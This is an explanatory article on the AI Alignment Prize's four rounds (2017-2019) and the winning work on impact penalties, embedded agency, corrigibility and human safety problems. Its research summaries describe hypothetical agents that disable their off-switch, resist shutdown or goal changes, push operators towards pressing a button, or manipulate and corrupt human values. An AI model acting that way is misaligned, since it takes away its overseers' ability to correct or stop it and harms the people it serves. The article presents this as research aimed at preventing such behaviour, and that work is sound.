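# The fourth and final round of the AI Alignment Prize, and why the prize ended

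## The prize, its rules and its four rounds, 2017 to 2019

The AI Alignment Prize was a small cash contest for public writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially those smarter than people, pursue the goals people intend. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, and Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on the forum LessWrong as cousin_it, launched it in November 2017. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded it. On 20 January 2019 Slepnev announced the results of the fourth round on LessWrong. The round had received ten entries over five and a half months, and four won prizes totalling $20,000. Slepnev closed the contest in the same post. He wrote that it had stimulated a lot of good work, but that participation had slowed from round to round and the organisers did not think it worth continuing in its current form.

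Alexander Turner won one of the two first prizes of $7,500 each, for a way of penalising an AI's side effects. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant shared the other, for a series of posts about agents that are part of the world they reason about. The two second prizes of $2,500 each went to Ryan Carey, for work on AI systems that accept correction, and to Wei Dai, for posts on how human values and judgement can fail.

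### AI alignment in 2017

People who worked on alignment in these years did not agree on exactly what the word meant. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, found no single accepted definition and cited one of Christiano's as among the simplest: an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) how to build agents that behave as their user intends. Both descriptions could apply to an ordinary program serving one person today. But Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, wanted ways to ensure that future machines smarter than humans would have goals aligned with humanity's, and they based their rules on that aim.

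The AI safety field was small. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, put all spending on AI safety in 2016 at about $6.6 million. The largest share went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers later won several of the prizes. In May 2018 Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, still called it an "emerging field". McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the field later grew from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025.

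The field was also informal. Much of its research appeared as posts on LessWrong or personal blogs, without peer review, and readers discussed it in the comments. The contest asked for links to web pages, which suited how the field already worked.

### The launch and the rules

Mowshowitz and Slepnev posted their first call on LessWrong on 3 November 2017. They offered $5,000 for publicly posted work that advanced the understanding of alignment, to encourage "more and better work" on a problem they thought under-studied, and they promised further prizes if this one succeeded. No organisation backed the contest, and Christiano provided the money. He had finished a doctorate in learning theory that year and gone on to alignment research at OpenAI, according to Filan (2021), who later interviewed him for a podcast.

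An entry could be any length, but it had to contain novel ideas about alignment and appear online for the first time between the launch and 31 December. Entrants could submit only their own work, by email or as a link in the comments. The organisers would divide the $5,000 among one to five winners, with at least $2,500 for the first, $1,000 for the second and $500 for each of the others. They said the judging would be subjective, and Christiano had the final word. Entrants who sent in a draft early might get comments in time to improve it.

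Mowshowitz and Slepnev accepted technical and philosophical work, as well as strategic research on the social, economic or political side of the problem. A reader asked whether a paper could qualify by showing that alignment was less of a problem than people thought, and was told that it could. They were not interested in general AI research, or in the dangers of existing machine learning systems except where these were relevant to future systems smarter than people.

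Other readers discussed the rules in the comments. One, who worked in alignment research, asked whether to stay out and leave room for others, and was told that the organisers certainly did not want to exclude experts. Teams could enter, and one person could submit many ideas but win only once. Another reader pointed out that late entrants could learn from everything posted earlier, so anyone who wanted to win had a reason to hold back ideas that the field would have liked to discuss sooner. This reader suggested that Christiano publicly promise to credit early entries when later ones built on them. The offer of feedback on early drafts already encouraged early posting a little, but only among entrants who valued the feedback more than the advantage they gave their rivals. Another commenter asked what chance an amateur had of contributing anything useful if professionals were submitting too.

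The organisers also wanted to raise the prestige of ideas that people publish on their own platforms. Mowshowitz called this one of the prize's key goals in a March 2018 reminder about the second round. He wrote that many of the best ideas come from such writing, and complained that people easily default to thinking of science as something that happens in official papers in official journals, and of blog posts as people having fun. When Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) announced the first results, one LessWrong reader said they had never realised that a blog post might be a legitimate entry, and might otherwise have submitted something. Another replied that old papers often read like blog posts anyway, and gave Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think as an example.

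Slepnev's feedback to entrants shows most clearly what the judges wanted. In *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*, Slepnev (2018) explained that most of his emails had made slight variations of the same point. He compared alignment research to building a bridge across a river. The near bank has materials that people understand, such as mathematics and computer science. The far bank has things like desire, empathy and respect, which look like usable parts from a distance, but nobody knows how they work inside. An entrant who proposes to make an AI safe by giving it empathy is using a part from the far bank before the bridge exists. Training a neural network to imitate the part does not solve this problem, he argued, because an imitation can pass many tests and still not behave well for the right reasons.

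One commenter thought this unfair to designers, arguing that a software architect begins with a rough sketch and specifies the components later, so an unexplained component is not a serious fault in an early plan. The commenter also counted breaking an impossible problem into very hard ones as progress. Slepnev answered that alignment was closer to fundamental science than to software development. He judged a text by whether it advanced his understanding of alignment, and he suggested telling contestants to push the frontier forward "by one inch" and leave the rest of the problem alone. The contest never had a more explicit criterion, and this was one organiser's view, given in a comment thread after the first round had ended.

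### The four rounds

| Round | Entry window | Results announced | Entries | Prizes | Money | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | 15 January 2018 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Scott Garrabrant |
| 2 | 15 January to 31 March 2018 | 16 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | 15 July 2018 | 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 | Vanessa Kosoy |
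| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 20 January 2019 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | Alexander Turner; Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant |

The organisers had worried that they would get nothing good, but the first round so exceeded their hopes that they tripled the prize pool. Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, won $5,000 for *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post that sorts the ways things go wrong when someone optimises a stand-in for a goal. Five people received $2,000 each. Vanessa Kosoy, also of MIRI, had proved performance bounds for agents that learn goals from each other. Tobias Baumann and Caspar Oesterheld, both of the Foundational Research Institute, had written on deflecting threats against an AI and on which decision theories arise from particular training environments. John Maxwell and Alex Mennen had no affiliation, so the contest did at first reach people outside the research institutes. Mowshowitz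 and colleagues said they were not fans of Maxwell's overall proposal and had paid for the philosophical ideas that came with it.

Round two opened on the day of those results with a guaranteed minimum of $10,000, and the organisers again paid more than they had promised. The first prize of $5,000 went this time to a long technical paper, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018). Everitt and Hutter studied agents built to maximise a reward function, the rule that scores an agent's actions or outcomes. They classified the ways such an agent can be misaligned and described remedies for each. For example, its designers may have specified the reward badly, or the agent may find a way to tamper with the reward signal. Garrabrant came second and won $4,000 for a group of LessWrong posts. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute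 in Oxford won $3,000 for posts on the many ways in which human values can be under-defined. Kosoy won $2,000 for a rigorous treatment of quantilization, an idea for softening the effects of extreme optimisation. Alex Zhu, the round's only unaffiliated winner, won $1,000.

Participation fell sharply in the third round. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported entries from 12 participants and awarded two prizes totaling $10,000, the guaranteed minimum. Kosoy won the first prize of $7,500 for *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, and Turner received $2,500 for two posts on limiting an AI's side effects.

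Kosoy's essay proposes a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, based on the branch of computer science that studies what a learner can learn and what resources it needs. In this theory, a guarantee of alignment would be a proven limit on "regret", the gap between how well an agent does and how well it would have done had it known its environment from the start. No such limit can hold in a world with traps, meaning mistakes that an agent can never undo, so Kosoy would have the agent occasionally hand control to a human adviser and learn from the adviser which actions are safe. The organisers found the essay much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject, and liked that it explained why Kosoy was working on these problems concretely enough for others to disagree. The essay offered a research plan more than a result, and work on the plan continues. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: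 Status 2023*, Kosoy (2023) judged the rate of progress per hour of work pretty good, with most of the work still to do.

Entries had dropped, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev suspected that two and a half months had been too short, so they kept the fourth round open for five and a half months, until the end of December 2018. The extra time did not bring in more participants. The organisers also asked each participant for a single entry, possibly in several parts, whereas earlier entrants had sent in lists of pieces on unrelated topics. They gave no reason for this limit. The guaranteed minimum stayed at $10,000, and they ended up paying out $20,000.

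### Counting the money and the entries

Over four rounds, Christiano's money paid for 17 prizes worth $60,000 in total. LessWrong's wiki page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but this looks like an addition error, because the four amounts listed beside it add up to $60,000. The page also lists 6, 5, 2 and 4 winners for the four rounds, but these are the numbers of prizes. Fourteen different people won, since a pair of authors shared a prize in both the second and fourth rounds, Garrabrant and Kosoy won three times each, and Turner won twice.

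The entry figures for the four rounds (40, 37, 12 and 10) mix two units. The organisers counted entries in the first, second and fourth rounds but participants in the third, when one participant could submit several pieces. An entry could also cover several posts, as in the second round, when the organisers accepted four of Garrabrant's posts as one entry. Part of the apparent drop between the second and third rounds may therefore come from the change of unit, and the published figures do not show how much. The last two figures are easier to compare because the fourth round allowed one entry per participant, so its ten entries came from about ten people. That is slightly fewer than the third round's 12 participants, though the fourth round was open for more than twice as long. The first round drew about twenty entries a month and the fourth fewer than two.

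The share of entries that won a prize rose from about one in seven in each of the first two rounds to two in five in the fourth. Prize money averaged roughly $400 per entry in the first two rounds and $2,000 in the fourth.

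## The two first prizes: attainable utility preservation and embedded agency

### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, won his first prize for *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, a LessWrong post that introduced a research paper on side effects. An agent built to maximise a reward function looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time, and gives no weight to anything the designer forgot to include. In *Impact Regularization*, Turner and Multicore give the example of an agent rewarded only for crossing a room, which makes a huge mess as it sprints to the other side. The designer could add penalties for the mess and for a broken vase, but no list of such penalties would be complete. An impact measure is a general penalty, added to the agent's objective, that discourages large side effects of every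 kind. The hard part is defining a large effect in terms a computer can use, without first writing down everything people care about.

Turner had already made one attempt, *Worrying about the Vase*, posted under the name TurnTrout. It proposed whitelisting, in which the agent may cause a few permitted kinds of change and is penalised for all others. But the penalty applies whoever makes the change. If a neighbour is about to cut down a tree, and felling trees is not on the list, the agent can keep its penalty low by stopping the neighbour. Alignment researchers call this clinginess. Excusing changes made by other people does not help much, because the agent then gains by getting them to do its damage. A commenter on Turner's later post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* considered penalising any departure from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But this would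 tie the world to one particular history, and it amounts to telling the agent to reach its goal without having any effect. For a while Turner took these failures as strong evidence that no simple idea lay behind the word "impact".

Turner then changed what he was trying to measure. A bomb that would ruin lives in a city harms nobody in an empty desert, though it still rearranges a great deal of matter. He concluded that impact is a change in the ability to achieve goals. Working out what all of humanity could achieve would be very complicated, so he used the agent's own abilities as a stand-in.

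The resulting method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task, each with its own reward function. The agent does not pursue these goals. It only keeps track of how well it could pursue them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the reward that the agent actually maximises as follows:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ] / [ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ]

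Here s is the current situation, a is the action being considered, ∅ is doing nothing, and R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took that action and then pursued only that goal, with later rewards counting slightly less. The numerator adds up how much the action changes these values in either direction. The denominator is their total under inaction, and dividing by it keeps the penalty from growing when the auxiliary rewards are all scaled up. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts and loosely expresses how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong.

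Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a shortcut, for a reward of 1, or by a detour, for 0.9. It also has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. The shortcut breaks something and cuts one of these values from 10 to 6, so the scaled penalty is 4/20 = 0.2. The detour leaves both values at 10 and has no penalty. The shortcut therefore scores 1 − 0.2λ and the detour scores 0.9. Once λ exceeds 0.5, the agent prefers the detour, without having been told that breaking the thing is bad.

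The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, even when the gains are useful, because an agent could otherwise benefit from preventing its own shutdown. An agent switched off by its operators can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch greatly raises its attainable values, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. One commenter on Turner's first post about AUP pointed out a drawback of this rule, which is that the formula does not distinguish a supervisor's command from a mere obstacle in the agent's way.

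The comparison with inaction also starts again from the current state at every step. Suppose the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. If the comparison were with a world in which the agent had never acted, it would keep incurring a penalty for the vase's survival, and it could end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

### The experiments

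Turner and his co-authors tested AUP in five gridworlds, small worlds made of squares, where the agent has at most 20 moves. In each, the agent should avoid one thing: pushing a crate into a corner where it gets stuck for good, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. An agent with no penalty has no reason to return the vase or block the pallet, so those two tests check for faults that a badly designed penalty introduces. The prize-winning post illustrated the off-switch task, which it called Survival, and a task called Sushi, in which the agent should reach its goal without stopping a person from eating sushi. Sushi and the pallet task both test whether the agent interferes with something already under way.

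| Agent | Crate | Pacing person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning with a perfect model | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, learning by trial and error | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, comparing with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, comparing with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
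| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Most surprisingly, the method worked with random auxiliary goals. Each goal assigned an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 to every state of the gridworld, and nobody chose the goals to describe the harm. The researchers used 30 by default, but five were enough in the crate test. They inferred that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve most others. A crate stuck in a corner makes many arrangements of the room impossible, so almost any set of goals will include some that become harder to achieve.

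The off-switch result is weaker than the top row suggests. Only an agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world both left the switch alone and passed every other test. The agent that learned by trial and error left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it never reached a goal square in any world. Reaching the goal ended the episode and wiped out every auxiliary value, so the penalty outweighed the reward. When Turner first posted the paper, the agent had succeeded in 14 of 20 runs of the crate test. He thought this was low and later updated the paper with better figures.

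Relative reachability, the main rival method, came from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, explained it as a penalty on the average drop in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with a baseline such as inaction. AUP replaces states with goals, and relative reachability is a special case of it. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five gridworld tests if it penalised gains and compared with inaction step by step. AUP's apparent lead in the table therefore supports those two design choices more than the move from states to goals. AUP has a clearer advantage in computation, because relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is infeasible in a large world, while AUP needs one set of values for each auxiliary goal.

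In 2020 Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in worlds with billions of states, up from dozens, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They used SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The level also contains fragile green patterns that don't affect the reward. The researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

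Learning the values of random goals over so many states would have taken far too long, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to estimate how much of this reward it could earn, and usually 3.9 million more on the task with a slowly rising penalty. The researchers mainly compared this agent with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained for the same total time on the task reward alone. For each task, they generally averaged results over four sets of eight levels, with five runs per set.

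On the easiest building task, AUP caused 27.8% of PPO's side effects. On a building task where new cells kept appearing at random, it caused 39% and earned 11% more reward than PPO. On one with more green patterns, it caused 63% and earned less reward than PPO. When the task was to remove red cells, AUP avoided only about a quarter of PPO's side effects. A cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting value, protected the green patterns better on two of the four tasks, but it earned less reward on all four, and usually none where cells appeared at random.

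These figures come from levels on which the agents had trained. When every episode used a new level, the most successful setting matched PPO's reward and cut side effects by about a fifth. Adding auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds, but here it made results worse, and the agent with eight of them earned almost no reward. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who did not settle on a reason. The extension therefore showed that AUP could work in a complex world with hardly any hand-tuned knowledge of what to protect, but it also undercut the simple explanation from the gridworlds that more random goals should mean more protection.

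### Objections and later history

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful. In a comment that Barnett quotes, Shah argued that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan, and still leave the agent able to do some useful work. The AUP researchers' answer was to start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent begins to work, which lowers the risk of ever running an agent that is not cautious enough. The SafeLife agents did complete their tasks, but SafeLife had no actions that were both very useful and very dangerous, which are the kind Shah worried about. Turner conceded that AUP would probably stop a well-meaning agent from securing a good future single-handedly, because it hinders good and bad agents alike from gaining power.

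Turner soon narrowed AUP's aim. In a reply under Barnett's survey, he called it a mistake to have introduced AUP with the set of all possible goals. He wanted an agent that achieves its own goal without gaining or losing power, such as one that makes paperclips but is penalized for becoming more or less able to make them. His doctoral thesis combined AUP with a formal theory of power, in which he proved that the best strategies for most reward functions tend to seek power. But he wrote that he was "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. Oliver Habryka, who recommended a grant for Turner's research, also thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment.

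By October 2024 Turner, who had joined Google DeepMind, thought the original examples "quaint". He had expected advanced AI to come from agents trained by reward in simulated games, but it had come largely from models that learn language. He wrote that a robot with a language model inside was unlikely to smash the vases to finish sooner if it understood that its owner wanted a clean room, though it might break them through clumsiness. He said the low-impact work had "not yet mattered" for artificial general intelligence. AUP might one day lead language-model agents to check with a person before doing something drastic, he thought, but asking them to check might be enough. He also put a warning on his website's copy of the winning post, which treats a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal. He had come to regard this as a serious misconception, because reward shapes the behaviour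 an AI learns but does not necessarily become its goal.

Other researchers have since built on AUP. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposed an agent with five objectives in strict order of priority, so that it accepts correction even when refusing would help with its task. The fourth objective, just above the task itself, is a version of AUP for agents that cannot see the whole state of the world. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which may be smaller AI models, and adjusted λ automatically after each failure or success. The original method offered no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often things would go wrong. In their tests on software tasks, weak overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned,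 a use close to the one Turner had imagined.

The method's stand-in still draws criticism. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options, whereas the paper's scheme puts harm to the people affected first. Turner had chosen the agent's abilities because they were easier to define and seemed to give better behaviour. In a gridworld, a crate in a corner limits everybody's options about equally. But an agent might well hurt someone without changing its own ability to do anything else.

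### Embedded agency

AUP assumes an agent that is separate from its world, with a fixed list of actions, a clear way of doing nothing and a way to predict the results of each choice. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI won the other first prize for *Embedded Agency* (2018), which examines what happens to assumptions like these when the agent is part of the world it acts on. They published it as a series of posts, with a shorter hand-drawn version, and a lightly rewritten paper followed in early 2019.

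Demski and Garrabrant begin with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he doesn't have to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and could alter or damage her own mind. Theorists understand agents like Alexei fairly well. Marcus Hutter, a winner in the second round, had described an ideal agent called AIXI that considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those produced by shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, and it is far larger than any environment it considers. Real robots and people are in Emmy's position, and there is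 no comparable theory for agents like her.

Demski and Garrabrant divide what is missing into four areas and stress that the four are closely connected. One is decision theory, the study of how to choose, where a rule that looks foolproof can fail in a strange way. Suppose an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It searches for proofs about its own behaviour. If it can prove that taking the $5 would bring more than taking the $10, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5.

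The problem comes from the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, from 1955, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. So the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

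Having the agent occasionally try each action at random does not fully solve the problem, because an action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken habitually. A security guard who steals once on a whim may get away with it, but an employer who can foresee theft will never hire a guard whose policy is to steal.

The second area is embedded world-models. Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts belief towards those that fit the evidence. Many of its guarantees assume that the set includes the truth. An agent smaller than its world cannot rely on that assumption, because it cannot store even one complete description of the world, let alone one that includes itself. Its predictions may still come close to those of its best hypothesis, but its beliefs can swing back and forth forever, and it may get causes wrong. The world can also change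 in response to the agent's model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately take a different route.

Robust delegation concerns an agent that makes a successor more intelligent than itself. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018) gives examples such as a person who builds an AI system to help with their goals, and an agent that has to trust its future selves. The maker decides what the successor will be like, but cannot follow all of its reasoning and so cannot easily check it. The successor must learn and respect the goals of a maker that is "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology". The last phrase means that the maker's goals may refer to things that do not exist in the form the maker supposes.

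Subsystem alignment is about conflict inside a single agent. An agent that wants to save the world may need money and create a part of itself that cares only about making money. That part could then suggest plans that look profitable and harmless but destroy the world to earn a little more. An agent can also create such a part by accident, when it searches a large space of possible solutions and finds one that is itself a system pursuing a goal.

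*Embedded Agency* solves none of these problems, and Demski and Garrabrant present it as an informal survey of obstacles. An engineer could fairly complain that nobody builds machine learning systems out of proof searches or AIXI. They anticipated something like this, and compared themselves to a computer scientist whose abstract model is too slow to run but explains something about programs that do run. The banknote example interested them because people choose the $10 without effort and nobody can yet explain formally how they do it, not because they expected future machines to pick up the wrong note. That is a good reason to study the puzzle, but it does not show that a solution would make any particular trained system safer. That case is easiest to make for subsystem alignment, since training a neural network is a search through a very large space, and the people running it do not know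 in advance what kind of system they will get.

Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated the series in August 2020. Some of its questions have since come up in work closer to present-day systems. Overman and Bayati face a practical form of the delegation problem when they use weak overseers to restrain a stronger agent, though they limit what the agent does without changing its goals. Nayebi extends his guarantees to agents that create further agents, where he meets a limit similar to those Emmy faces. If an attacker can modify an agent arbitrarily, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever resist correction. Nayebi could restore a workable check only by limiting it to a fixed number of future steps.

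## The two second prizes: corrigibility and the safety of human values

Ryan Carey's winning post was about AI systems that accept correction from people. Wei Dai asked in his two posts what happens if those people have poor judgement, or lose the judgement they had.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

An AI is corrigible if it does not interfere when its operators try to correct it by changing its goals, limiting what it does or switching it off. *Corrigibility*, a short reference article, also describes a stronger property, where the AI would actively help with correction, for example by rebuilding its shutdown button if something destroyed it. The article leaves this out of the main definition because people might prefer an AI to stay passive about its own shutdown.

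Most goals give an agent a reason to resist being shut down or having its goal changed. A robot built only to fetch coffee cannot fetch any once someone has switched it off, so it does better by staying on, even if it has no fear of death. If its operators plan to make it fetch tea instead, it has a reason to resist that too, because it judges the plan by its current goal and the change would mean less coffee. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* extends this reasoning to an AI with almost any goal.

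An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down. A post by Aslund and Carey uses U_N for the score the agent normally maximises and U_S for the score that replaces it when someone presses the button. If the agent expects 10 from U_N without a press and 4 from U_S with one, it gains 6 by keeping people away from the button. If the designers raise the expected U_S to 15, the agent gains 5 by pressing the button itself or alarming someone into pressing it. Removing both incentives requires the two expected scores to be exactly equal in every situation the agent meets.

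*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

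In a counterfactual approach, the agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button, whatever the real chance, but shuts down if somebody does. Suppose it could spend an hour disabling the button. An ordinary agent would weigh the lost hour against the risk of being stopped. The counterfactual agent leaves the button alone because its planning ignores that risk and counts only the lost hour.

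In October 2018, Carey, posting as RyanCarey, discussed the weaknesses of this kind of scheme in *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility: bad bets, defending against backstops, and overconfidence*.

Planning on a false assumption could lead the agent to make bad bets. It would accept a bet that pays $1 if nobody presses the button and costs $1,000 if somebody does, even when a press is almost certain, because it gives a press no weight. For the same reason, a factory robot might start a process that is dangerous to leave half finished. The assumption also covers only the button, so the agent still has its usual reason to guard against a person who stands ready to cut the power if the button fails.

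Carey had already studied what happens when an agent is wrongly sure of itself. MIRI (2017) announced his paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a reply to *The Off-Switch Game* by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It also reported that Carey was leaving to work on AI safety with Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute. *The Off-Switch Game* proposes making the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them decide. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to a person, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and switching off is also worth 0. Waiting for the person, who will allow the good action and stop the bad one, is worth 5 on average.

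That gain comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty. If a programming error makes the agent certain that the action is worth +10, it expects to gain nothing by waiting, and it will go ahead if delay has even the slightest disadvantage. Carey concluded that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on something easier to get right than a whole model of human preferences, such as one small component that people have checked.

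### Later work on corrigibility

Carey developed the subject further with Tom Everitt, who had shared first prize in the second round. Their paper *Human Control* (2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They drew the situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show how the agent's choices, the human's instructions and the outcomes affect one another. They defined shutdown instructability in terms of how the agent behaves, without assuming anything about what it wants.

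The property has three parts. The agent obeys requests to shut down. The human is vigilant, which roughly means that they ask for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them than stopping. The agent is also cautious, so stopping it does not itself leave the human worse off than if it had never run. Together, these protect the human, who will ask the agent to stop if its course is harmful, and it will stop safely. An agent that hid evidence of harm would fail the test even if it obeyed every command, because the human would no longer be vigilant.

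Carey and Everitt proved that such an agent avoids harming the user and preserves the user's control. But they shifted much of the difficulty to the concepts of vigilance and caution, which depend on what is good for the human. A cautious factory robot, for example, would have to know which half-finished processes are dangerous and whom they could harm. Carey and Everitt's new algorithm uses both concepts, and they acknowledged that its usefulness would depend on whether anyone could approximate them in practice.

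Other researchers tried to repair the counterfactual idea. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* builds an agent from two subagents, one acting as if the button is certain to stay unpressed and the other as if it is certain to be pressed. Either can veto a plan, in which case the agent takes a default action. Doing nothing is the natural default, but if the subagent responsible for shutdown is satisfied with doing nothing, it will veto every plan and the agent will be useless. The proposal also faces the bad-bets objection, since both subagents act on beliefs about the button that may be false.

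In 2025 Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent can prefer a good hour to a bad hour, but has no preference between one hour and two. He proved that, given some further conditions, the agent would maximise expected value while ignoring the probability of each length, so it would not give anything up to postpone its shutdown. This is less drastic than making the agent assume that shutdown never happens, because it still considers what each plan would achieve if cut short. But it might still prepare badly, since it ignores how likely an early shutdown is.

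Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, suggested a more radical change, making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, explained the reasoning in an interview with Wilbin. Earlier approaches had mostly added corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal, such as making the world good, so the AI still had reasons to get around the constraint. Harms would train a model to defer to human control and give it no moral values.

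Harms later found serious faults in his own proposal. He wrote that his mathematical version of the goal would give an agent an incentive to ruin the universe and to become incorrigible in the process. Removing the competing goals does not help much if nobody can specify the one that is left. He had also hoped that an AI trained to be roughly corrigible would help its makers find and fix the remaining errors, as a ball near the bottom of a bowl rolls the rest of the way. He later thought this comparison made the process look easier than it would be without better theory.

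Paul Christiano, who funded the prize, used the word "corrigibility" more broadly. The Alignment Newsletter summarised his view that a corrigible agent helps its operator even with tasks that would change the agent itself. An agent that chooses each action according to what its operator would prefer it to do now will let itself be switched off if the operator wants to be able to do that. In a comment on *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018), Christiano agreed that nobody had yet defined the concept precisely or found a training method sure to produce it. Such an agent also depends heavily on its operator's preferences, and it might satisfy them more easily by first making the operator easier to please, for example by getting them addicted to a drug.

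### Human safety problems

Wei Dai's winning posts start with the human operator. Dai used the term "human safety problems" for the ways human values and judgement can fail or be corrupted, as an AI's can. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of the human as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed safety tests only in a very narrow range of situations.

Machine learning systems often do badly when conditions differ from those they trained on (distributional shift). They can also give wildly wrong answers to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has found or altered to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. People learned their values in a small range of circumstances, and an AI could quickly take them far outside it.

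*Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* separates accidental from intentional corruption of human values. The first problem is how to stop "aligned" AIs from corrupting those values by accident. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what its user most enjoys is searching through possible experiences, and may find something like a much stronger version of video game addiction. An AI asked for help with a moral question might produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. AIs might also give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up.

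The second problem is how to defend against AIs that corrupt people's values on purpose. Dai expected a world of many AIs with different owners, who could gain by using them to change what other people want. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target now holds the desired belief, but a defender has no such test because it is hard to tell manipulation from useful information. People could cut off all outside contact, but they would lose the conversations through which their values improve. Dai thought this contest would favour people with simple, fixed values over those who were still unsure what was right.

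*Three AI Safety Related Ideas* was three posts in one, because a health problem made it hard for Dai to type for long. The first idea was that AI designers have both an opportunity and an obligation to address human safety problems, and should not start by assuming that humans are safe. They might even transfer power from people who are probably unsafe to AIs designed to be safer, or help people reflect better on their values.

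The second idea was a hybrid design in which the AI's final goal would refer to the considered conclusions of idealised humans, such as simulated people living in a safe and supportive environment where nobody could manipulate them. Running the simulation would take far too much computing, so the designers would hint to the AI that it could learn from real people in the meantime. If those people later became corrupted, a sufficiently powerful AI could stop relying on them and work directly from its final goal.

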